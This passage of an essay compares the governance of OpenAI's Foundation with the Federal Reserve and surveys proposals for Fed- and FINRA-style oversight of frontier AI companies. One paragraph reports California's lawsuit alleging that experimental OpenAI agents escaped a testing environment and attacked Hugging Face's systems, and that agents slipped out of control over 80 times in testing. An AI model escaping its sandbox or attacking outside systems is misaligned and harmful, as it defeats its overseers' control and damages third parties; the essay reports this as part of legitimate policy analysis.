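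Whether that was a good trade for the charity depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on all investors together came to $1 trillion, an invented figure. If the company were worth $850 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26 percent stake would be worth $221 billion. If the company were worth $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the caps, while the stake would be worth $780 billion. The two arrangements pay the same if the company is worth about $1.35 trillion. The charity gave up most of the benefit of an extreme success, the outcome the caps were meant for, in return for a large and more certain sum.

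OpenAI also gave up some power over Microsoft. Under the old contract, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that the new contract left that decision to an independent panel of experts and extended Microsoft's licence to 2032, including models built after AGI.

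The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. It comes from a separate class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic uses the same name for stock that has almost no votes.) The signed terms with California, in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), include the following:

- **Directors:** Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell itself.
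- **Safety decisions:** On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all.
- **Safety and Security Committee:** This committee of the Foundation's board can order safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
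- **Separate directors:** Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
- **Notice:** The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense.

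Delaware's conditions are nearly the same, though its announcement calls for "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" without specifying how many days.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than anything in the PBC statute. In the earlier hypothetical release, it would require OpenAI's directors to ignore the stockholders' average gain. Its weakness is that someone must judge which decisions count as safety decisions. Setting a subscription price clearly does not, but choosing how many weeks to spend on testing involves both safety and money, and the company's directors will often be the first to classify it.

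The committee's power to delay a model is also better suited to a dispute than the power the board used in 2023 to dismiss a popular chief executive. A delay is a smaller step and gives employees less reason to revolt.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the company had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it needed commercial funding to develop advanced AI, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports.

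A nine-person jury in Oakland decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he had not understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury concluded that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* puts between August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he would appeal.

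The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. It also shows one advantage of a public enforcer, because California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable-trust case.

The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. OpenAI had filed a confidential prospectus by the end of June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $852 billion earlier that year.

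As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, people who buy stock in the offering will have no say in appointing directors. They can still sell if they dislike a decision, and employees' wealth will depend on the share price. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that in a December memo, Brockman called revenue the company's most important business metric and told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission". OpenAI was already under pressure at the time, with revenue about 20 percent below its internal goal.

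### Whether the Foundation is independent of the company

By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September and had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal after a year, says that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined both boards in July, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

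Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board, too few to form a majority. For the Foundation to replace that board, six directors would have to vote for it, and at least four of them would be voting to replace a board they sat on. The 2023 board had an easier task, since only two of its six members had to be outvoted.

Having some of the same directors on both boards has an advantage. Directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing, while a separate board would rely on what managers chose to tell it, as Anthropic's trustees largely do. The California terms also require a majority of independent directors on the company's board, and yearly training for anyone who serves on both boards, meant to ensure that they serve the mission. But the company's own board decides who counts as independent, and the company's chief compliance officer helps to give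 the training, so neither requirement is much of a check on directors who already favour the company.

The critics also allege financial conflicts. They point to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the deal, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. They add that Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, runs one of OpenAI's business partners. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

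Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes slightly too far, because the 2023 board did try, but three of the four directors lost their seats as a result. Jennings defended the deal as one that "requires primacy for safety and security", and the written terms do require that. It is less clear that a board made up mostly of the company's own directors will insist on it.

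The Foundation has so far acted more like a rich owner than an active charity. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. It planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, which is still less than 1 percent of its holdings.

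### Whether the officials will act

Both attorneys general hold elected office, although the governor first appointed Bonta, to fill a vacancy in 2021. Their states also benefit from the companies they oversee. The California agreement begins by citing OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue, and its first term keeps the headquarters in the state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed that commitment alongside safety among the concessions he had won. California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

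The terms depend on the firmness of the people who hold these offices. Ending the California agreement takes both sides' written consent, so OpenAI cannot end it on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to weaker terms. The Foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N shares. It would have to give only 21 days' notice, a short time to analyse a complicated deal, and an attorney general who objected would probably have to persuade a court to stop it.

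Bonta has nevertheless shown that he will confront the company. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

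OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better safeguards. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

No court has ruled on the allegations, but the incident shows a limit of the Safety and Security Committee. Its strongest stated power is to halt a model's release, and these models caused damage before any release. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, but a few part-time directors are unlikely to catch a failure that the company's own monitoring missed.

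The suit also relies less on the nonprofit structure than the theory would suggest. It uses California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which the state could also use against a company that no charity controls. Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant, together with the company it is supposed to control.

The 2025 agreement entitled Bonta to quarterly meetings with senior company staff and timely information about operations. Yet the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, the agreement has not given the attorney general the inside information that would make this kind of oversight better than ordinary law enforcement. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition is now asking Bonta to use his power over the charity more directly. It wants an independent valuation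 of the nonprofit's assets before the listing and a review of the nonprofit's board for conflicts of interest, according to Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

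## How the Federal Reserve joins private ownership to public control

Public officials vote inside the Federal Reserve, whereas state attorneys general monitor OpenAI's charity from outside and may have to go to court when they object.

The system has three main parts. Twelve regional Reserve Banks lend to commercial banks, process payments and issue dollar notes. The Board of Governors in Washington oversees them. The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of governors and Reserve Bank presidents, decides on interest rates. The Board is a government agency and the Reserve Banks resemble private corporations, so the whole is both public and private, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Who Owns the Federal Reserve Banks?*

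### The 1913 compromise

The federal charter of the Second Bank of the United States ran out in 1836, and the country had no central bank for more than 75 years. After a severe banking panic in 1907, many bankers and politicians agreed that the country needed one but disagreed about who should run it. Under a plan named after Senator Nelson Aldrich, banks would have chosen most of the directors. Opponents feared this would give Wall Street control of the nation's credit, and wanted the government in charge.

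The Federal Reserve Act, which President Woodrow Wilson signed in December 1913, was a compromise between bankers and politicians. Bankers would own the regional banks and elect most of their directors, but a central board of presidential appointees would have authority over those banks. Wilson refused to give bankers seats on the board and offered them an advisory council instead. Congress also allowed the government to hold stock in the regional banks in case banks and the public bought too little. Member banks bought enough that this was never necessary, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

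The administration originally had two automatic seats on the central board, held by the Treasury secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks. Congress removed both officials in 1935 and lengthened the other members' terms from 12 to 14 years, according to another note in the U.S. Code. The board remained under public control.

### Stock that banks must buy and cannot sell

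Each Reserve Bank has its own federal charter, and under the Federal Reserve Act the bank exists until Congress dissolves it or it forfeits the charter by breaking the law. The banks that own a Reserve Bank's stock cannot vote to change its purpose, whereas stockholders of a Delaware corporation can do so if the board agrees.

Banks that choose a national charter must be members of the Federal Reserve System, and state-chartered banks can apply to join, according to the Federal Reserve's audited accounts for 2025.

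According to the Federal Reserve's accounts to the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026), each member bank must subscribe for stock worth 6 percent of its own capital and surplus, which is roughly its owners' stake in the business. It pays half at once and owes the rest on demand. A bank with $10 billion of capital and surplus would subscribe for $600 million of stock and pay $300 million at once. Members cannot sell the stock or pledge it for a loan.

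Banks with more than $10 billion in assets (a threshold that rises with inflation) earn a yearly dividend of 6 percent or the yield at the latest auction of ten-year Treasury notes, whichever is lower. Smaller banks earn 6 percent. If the yield were 4.5 percent, the bank in the example would receive $13.5 million for the year. It could never receive more than $18 million a year, however much its Reserve Bank earned.

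The dividend does not fall when the Reserve Banks lose money, either. They lost $18.7 billion on their operations in 2025 and still paid member banks $1.7 billion in dividends. The stock works more like a bond than ordinary stock, so its owners have almost no financial reason to push for higher profits.

Unlike an ordinary stockholder, a member bank is liable for its Reserve Bank's debts, up to twice the face value of the stock it subscribed for, or $1.2 billion in the example. The member is unlikely to have to pay, because a Reserve Bank can pay its debts with money it creates. But the rule is a precedent for making the owners of a federally chartered company bear losses beyond what they invested.

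Buying more stock does not bring more votes. Each member bank casts one vote in an election for directors, regardless of its holding.

### Who chooses a Reserve Bank's president

Nine directors, in three classes, oversee each Reserve Bank and serve three-year terms:

- Class A directors represent the member banks, which elect them.
- Class B directors represent the public, but the member banks elect them too. They cannot work for a bank or sit on its board.
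- Class C directors also represent the public, and the Board of Governors appoints them. They cannot even own bank stock. One of them chairs the Reserve Bank's board.

The Board of Governors sorts the member banks into three groups by size, and each group elects one Class A and one Class B director. This stops the largest banks from filling all six seats.

Banks elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors. Until 2010 all nine chose the Reserve Bank's president, so the six could outvote the Board's three appointees. That year the Dodd-Frank Act took the vote away from the Class A directors, who represent the banks. The U.S. Code now gives the choice to the three Class B directors, whom banks elect, and the three Class C directors, whom the Board appoints, so neither group has a majority. The Board must also approve the new president, who serves for five years.

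The banks' remaining role draws criticism. *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes* (Katz and Miran, 2024) objects that private interests control the Reserve Banks without democratic legitimacy, and proposes that state governors choose the directors. The objection is reasonable, although the banks have only weak, indirect influence over votes on interest rates.

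### The governors and the twelve votes on interest rates

The Board has seven governors, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve 14-year terms, and a new term starts on 1 February of every even-numbered year, according to the Federal Reserve's page on the Board. If every governor served a full term, a President would fill two seats in four years and would fill a fourth, enough for a majority, only in the eighth year. In practice governors often leave early, which gives Presidents more seats to fill.

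A governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, and so has no need to please the President to win another. Under the Federal Reserve Act, governors cannot hold bank stock, and no two can come from the same Reserve Bank's district. Governors who leave without serving a full term cannot work for a member bank for two years, which gives them a reason to stay.

The President also picks a chair from among the governors, with the Senate's consent. The chair's term is only four years, but losing the post does not end a governor's term on the Board. Jerome Powell stayed on the Board in 2026 after Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

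A President can remove a governor only for cause. The Supreme Court upheld that rule 5–4 in June 2026 and held that the governor must first receive notice and a chance to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

The Federal Open Market Committee has twelve votes. The seven governors have one each, the president of the New York Reserve Bank always has one, and the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents take turns with the remaining four. If the governors agree, they win seven to five even when every voting president opposes them. With one governor's seat empty they would still win six to five, with two empty the vote could be tied, and with three empty the presidents would have the majority. As with Anthropic's Trust, the governors' formal control depends on someone filling the seats.

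Commercial banks have only indirect influence over monetary policy. They elect half of the directors who choose a Reserve Bank's president, the Board of Governors can reject that choice, and at most five presidents vote on the Federal Open Market Committee at a time.

The governors also have powers that the presidents lack. The Board alone sets the interest rate that the Reserve Banks pay on commercial banks' deposits, and it can change that rate at any time. At least every 14 days, the directors of each Reserve Bank propose the rate at which it lends to banks, but the Board makes the final decision.

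### Where the money comes from and where it goes

The Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget. The Board covers its expenses by charging the Reserve Banks in proportion to their capital and surplus, and by law this money does not count as government funds. The President does not review the Board's budget, according to the U.S. government's *Financing Vehicles and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve*. In the first half of 2026, the Board charged the Reserve Banks $1.8 billion for its operations and for producing currency.

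The Reserve Banks can easily afford this because they create money and use it to buy bonds. In those six months they earned $84.8 billion in interest, almost all of it on government debt and mortgage securities. They paid out $65.4 billion in interest, mostly to banks that keep deposits with them. After other costs, they had about $14.1 billion to distribute:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dividends to member banks | $0.9 billion |
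| Cash paid to the Treasury | $5.2 billion |
| Recovery of earlier losses | $8.0 billion |

The Reserve Banks have reached the $6.785 billion limit on their combined surplus, and by law the rest of their profit goes to the Treasury. In normal times the public therefore receives nearly all the profit of a system whose stock belongs to private banks.

The Reserve Banks have only recently had losses to recover. After the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2022, its payments to financial institutions exceeded its income from bonds and services, as Kitco's *US Fed's loss narrows sharply to $19.6 billion in 2025* (2026) explains. The Reserve Banks lost $77.6 billion in 2024, far more than their capital of about $44 billion. An ordinary company would have needed a rescue, but the Reserve Banks recorded the shortfall as a "deferred asset", a running total of what they must earn before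 full payments to the Treasury resume. It stood at $235.5 billion in June 2026. Clearing it at the pace of the first half of 2026 would take almost 15 years, although the second quarter was much stronger than the first.

Their accounts do not even include a cash-flow statement, because for a central bank cash is "not a primary concern".

### Which features an AI charter could copy

Seven features of this design could serve as models for a frontier AI company, or for a body that oversees several. Some depend on the power to create money or on a goal that outsiders can measure, and AI companies have neither.

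| Feature | Does it depend on creating money or on a measurable goal? |
|---|---|
| Mandatory membership | No |
| Capped private return | Largely on creating money |
| Public appointees in the deciding seats | No |
| Long, staggered terms | No, but removal protection may not carry over |
| Independent money | On creating money, although a levy could replace it |
| Supervision of members | Partly on creating money |
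| Narrow mandate | On a measurable goal |

Congress could require membership or reserve board seats for public appointees in almost any industry. The Federal Reserve Act's disclosure rules would also be easy to copy. The Board must record its policy votes and the reasons for them, report both to Congress every year, and commission an annual independent audit (Federal Reserve, 2026).

A cap on returns would be harder for frontier AI companies to copy. The paid-in stock of all twelve Reserve Banks came to $40.9 billion in June 2026, or 0.6 percent of their assets. The Reserve Banks barely need this money, and the law requires member banks to provide it. AI companies have to persuade investors who can put their money elsewhere. The shares in Anthropic's offering were worth about $81 billion at the offer price, roughly twice the Reserve Banks' paid-in stock. Few investors would have bought them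 if dividends had been capped at 6 percent and the shares could not be sold.

Any organisation can have long, staggered terms, though 14 years may be too long for a field that changes as fast as AI. Protection from removal is less certain. On the day the Supreme Court upheld it for the Federal Reserve, it struck down similar protection at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the Court's rule that Presidents can dismiss senior executive officials at will. The Court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, and an AI agency would have no comparable history. Jones Day (2026) adds that it remains unclear how much executive power even the Federal Reserve can have while keeping this protection. This is a particular problem for an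 AI agency because its main work would probably be inspecting companies and enforcing rules.

An AI overseer could fund itself by charging the companies, as the Board charges the Reserve Banks. The Board's expenses reduce what the Treasury receives but not the member banks' dividends, so these owners have no reason to oppose them. A levy on AI companies, however, would reduce stockholders' profits, which would give the companies a strong reason to lobby for a smaller one.

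The Federal Reserve's power to lend also strengthens its supervision. The Reserve Banks supervise bank holding companies and state-chartered members, among others. If a bank uses too much credit for speculation, the Board can suspend its access to Reserve Bank loans after a hearing. An AI overseer could impose fines or withhold licences, but it would not automatically control something the companies needed in an emergency.

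The Federal Reserve's mandate may be the hardest part of its design to reproduce in an AI company's charter. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Its monetary policy committee has set a numerical target for stable prices, the "2 percent longer-run inflation objective" in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Anyone can compare that target with the published inflation rate, so voters can judge how well officials are doing even though they cannot remove them.

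Nobody can check in the same way how well a board prevents rare disasters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful board keeps the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and a careless one lets it reach 5 percent. Their chances of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent and 60 percent, so a clean record over a decade would be only weak evidence that a board was careful.

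Even a numerical target does not keep a mandate narrow. Katz and Miran argue that the Federal Reserve has moved into political choices about who gets credit, through emergency lending, purchases of mortgage securities and bank regulation. They want Presidents to be able to dismiss governors at will, which gives them a reason to stress this expansion, but the Federal Reserve's work has widened. Bank supervision has no equivalent of the 2 percent target, and it is the Federal Reserve function most like what an AI overseer would do.

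## The case for a Federal Reserve-style charter for AI companies

Unlike bank supervisors, the people who oversee Anthropic and OpenAI do not hold public office. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Some of these people may have excellent judgment, but the public did not elect them or the people who appointed them.

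The case for a Federal Reserve-style charter starts from the idea that if a few people can decide whether to release a model that could harm millions, the people at risk should have some say in who decides. Voters who dislike the Federal Reserve's governors can at least vote against the President who nominated them or the senators who confirmed them. This control is slow and weak, but the public has no comparable control over Anthropic's trustees.

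Supporters want to leave the rest in private hands, because a government that took over AI companies would have to find the money and engineers itself. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, describes policymakers and executives as "grasping for some kind of middle option" between laissez-faire and measures like nationalisation or a moratorium.

AI companies accept part of the argument. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* said in June 2026 that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. Mark Thomas reported in Lawfare that 80 percent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. That does not mean they want public directors, however, and an ordinary agency could satisfy most of them.

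The main proposals would each copy only part of the Federal Reserve. One would give a company's safety staff the protections that Fed officials have. Another would use a federal charter to change who sits on the company's board. A third, which came closest to adoption, would create an industry-funded regulator. It would combine private money with public supervision, as the Fed does, but most of its details come from a different body.

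### Protected safety teams inside a company

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) names the Federal Reserve as a model for how a company should treat its own safety staff, using OpenAI as the main example. Caputo is a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

At that time, OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, its members rotated every year, and no rule protected them from removal. The board relied on these people to tell it about risks, so the chief executive controlled the information the board needed to check the chief executive.

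Caputo proposed that the safety teams report directly to the board, and suggested three further changes:

- **Removal protection:** Leaders could no longer freely dismiss members of the teams.
- **Board ratification:** The board would have to approve appointments, where before the chief executive only had to consult it.
- **Separate money:** The company would set aside a fund that did not depend on its growth, so that staff who opposed a release would not be risking their own pay.

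The fund would be affordable. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer's pay. At that rate, a team of 200 would cost $200 million a year. If the company could safely spend 4 percent of the fund each year, it would need to set aside $5 billion, about a third of 1 percent of Anthropic's value at its listing. Computing for the tests would cost extra.

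Caputo admits that protected teams would slow decisions and use resources. Critics of independent agencies make the same complaint about officials a President cannot fire. But Caputo points out that a President is supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's leaders also pursue profit, so there is more reason to insulate people from a chief executive than from a President.

An AI company could also legally protect its head of safety from removal more firmly than Congress can protect the heads of most regulators. The Supreme Court's limits on removal protection apply to officials who exercise the President's power, and a company's safety staff do not exercise that power.

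But the board could end the protection whenever it wanted unless the company put it in the charter, and even a charter can change if the board and stockholders agree. Caputo concedes that strong internal institutions may not be enough, as OpenAI's 2023 board found, and that outside regulation would still be necessary. The proposal also does not solve the mandate problem, because although safety staff would be freer to disagree with the chief executive, the public would have no part in choosing them.

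### New directors under a federal charter

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, which did not mention AI and which Congress never passed, would have required any US company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to get a charter from a new federal office. The company's directors would have had to consider employees, customers and communities along with stockholders, much as a PBC's directors do, but the company could not have opted out. Employees would have elected at least 40 percent of the directors. If a state attorney general asked, the office could have revoked the charter of a company that broke the law repeatedly and seriously.

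OpenAI and Anthropic are both well above the bill's revenue threshold. On a seven-seat board like Anthropic's, 40 percent comes to 2.8 seats, so employees would elect three directors and stockholders could still elect a majority of four.

An AI company's employees probably would not protect the public either. They know more than most outsiders about how a model behaves, but many own stock in the company. When OpenAI's staff pressed for Altman's return in 2023, a lucrative share sale was at risk, and employee directors might have been the first to vote to bring him back.

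Congress could adapt the idea by reserving seats for public appointees. If stockholders and employees each elected three of seven directors and the President appointed the seventh, the public director would break the tie when the two groups split three to three. But the public director would lose whenever the groups agreed, as they often would on a profitable release. Public appointees would need four of the seven seats to decide disputes between the company and the public.

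The federal plans that drew the most attention in 2026 would not have changed company boards. Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, which could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) also calls for a new expert agency, with duties that extend to competition and data protection.

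### An industry body under federal supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. Firms must join and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Its board has twelve governors from outside the industry and ten from inside it.

Google adapted the idea to AI in its June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. It called the new body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, and listed among its models FINRA, state bar associations and the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries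 of What Counts as Harm*. The body would set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits", according to Google's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). A company that declined an audit would seemingly face no penalty.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his plan, the body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, and startups and academics below that level would be exempt. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before companies could deploy it in the US. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that companies could not train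 models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but did not say who would appoint them. Thomas complained that the proposals had said little about such details, and supplied the most complete design so far:

- **Membership:** Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations would have to join. The supervising agency would control this threshold, because established companies would want to set it to their own advantage.
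- **Board:** Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Each would serve a staggered term of more than four years, and only the board could remove one.
- **Appointments:** A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto the choice.
- **Rules:** The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also ask for a rule on a given topic by a deadline and write its own if the answer was inadequate.
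- **Enforcement:** Models, including those that a company uses only internally, would have to pass safety tests. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.
- **Money:** The body would charge the firms that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single AI company could then threaten to withhold its share.

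The supervisor would be an enlarged Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing office, which belongs to the Commerce Department.

Thomas's appointment rule is the weakest part of the design. It is meant to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it also gives industry governors a veto over who oversees their companies. On a board with FINRA's numbers, two empty independent seats would turn a 12–10 independent majority into a 10–10 tie, and a third would give the industry a 10–9 majority. Industry governors could keep those seats empty by refusing every candidate, unless departing governors stayed until they were replaced.

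A FINRA-style body also would not give public appointees control of its board. The President nominates every governor of the Federal Reserve, whereas in Thomas's design the government could reject board candidates but not choose them. The public would exercise its authority through the supervisor, which could block or replace the board's rules.

### How the federal plan stalled

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after he published the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. That plan's body would report to the SEC, and President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and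 Elon Musk were among those who praised Hassabis's recommendations (Claims Journal, 2026).

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a new AI regulator, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled by late August. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken to Trump separately. They worried about who would run the regulator and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump did not agree to set it up. In September he said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

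OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed that month that the three were working together on an idea from Hassabis's proposal (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and launch it by early 2027. Reports said it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but did not describe any enforcement powers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026)). The companies based the plan on FINRA, but without a supervisor or compulsory membership, the new body would lack what makes FINRA's rules binding.

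The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. Companies that signed its accord on 29 September promised controls on dangerous model behaviour, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The last two promises look a little like Caputo's proposal because they give the board safety information through a route the chief executive does not fully control. But Baker Botts' account mentions no protection against removal for safety staff and no separate fund.

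Bessent has also changed his position, and by October he was calling on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. A federal task force is due to report on AI risks and the government's responsibilities in early 2027. When it met six of the companies on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August, now plans to spend more time on policy (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)). But no federal body exists, and a binding one would need an act of Congress.

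### Illustration: a Reserve Bank for AI

The following example, which nobody has proposed in this form, copies the Federal Reserve as closely as possible for a group of frontier AI companies that share one testing institute.

| Federal Reserve | Invented AI version |
|---|---|
| National banks must join and buy stock in a Reserve Bank | Companies that train very large models must join the institute and buy its stock |
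| The stock pays at most 6 percent and members cannot sell it | The same rule applies to the institute's stock, but not to the companies' own shares |
| Banks elect three Class A directors to represent them | Companies elect three directors, with one vote each |
| Banks elect three Class B directors from outside banking | Companies elect three directors from outside the AI industry |
| The Board of Governors appoints three Class C directors | A public board appoints three directors |
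| Class B and C directors choose the Reserve Bank's president, and the Board approves the choice | The equivalent six directors choose a chief examiner, and the public board approves the choice |
| The President nominates seven governors and the Senate confirms them | The same |
| Seven governors and five Reserve Bank presidents vote on interest rates | Seven governors, the chief examiner and the heads of four testing divisions vote on releases |
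| Reserve Banks lend to banks in an emergency | No good equivalent |

Suppose that a member company has finished a new model and wants to release it. The decision would go through four steps:

1. The company gives the institute the model 30 days before the planned release, the longest period in Hassabis's plan.
2. The institute's staff test it, and the chief examiner reports the results to the twelve-member committee.
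3. The committee votes on whether the company may release the model.
4. If the committee approves, the company's own board decides whether and when to go ahead.

The public body could stop a release but not force one, so Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's safety committee could still delay a model the governors had approved.

As at the Federal Reserve, the governors would win whenever all seven agreed. If they split, the staff could decide the outcome. For example, if four governors wanted to hold the model back and three wanted to release it, the staff could side with the three and release it by eight votes to four, against the wishes of most of the public's appointees. The companies would have some indirect influence on that result because they elect half of the directors who choose the chief examiner.

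The law would also have to specify what happens in a tie. With two governors' seats empty, the vote could be five to five. A tie would block a release if models need the committee's approval, and allow it if companies can release models unless the committee stops them. Requiring approval is safer, although a President who disliked the system could then stall every release by leaving seats empty.

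Copying a Reserve Bank's board into one company's charter, without the public board that oversees it, would be a mistake because the company's owners would elect six of the nine directors and could outvote the public's three.

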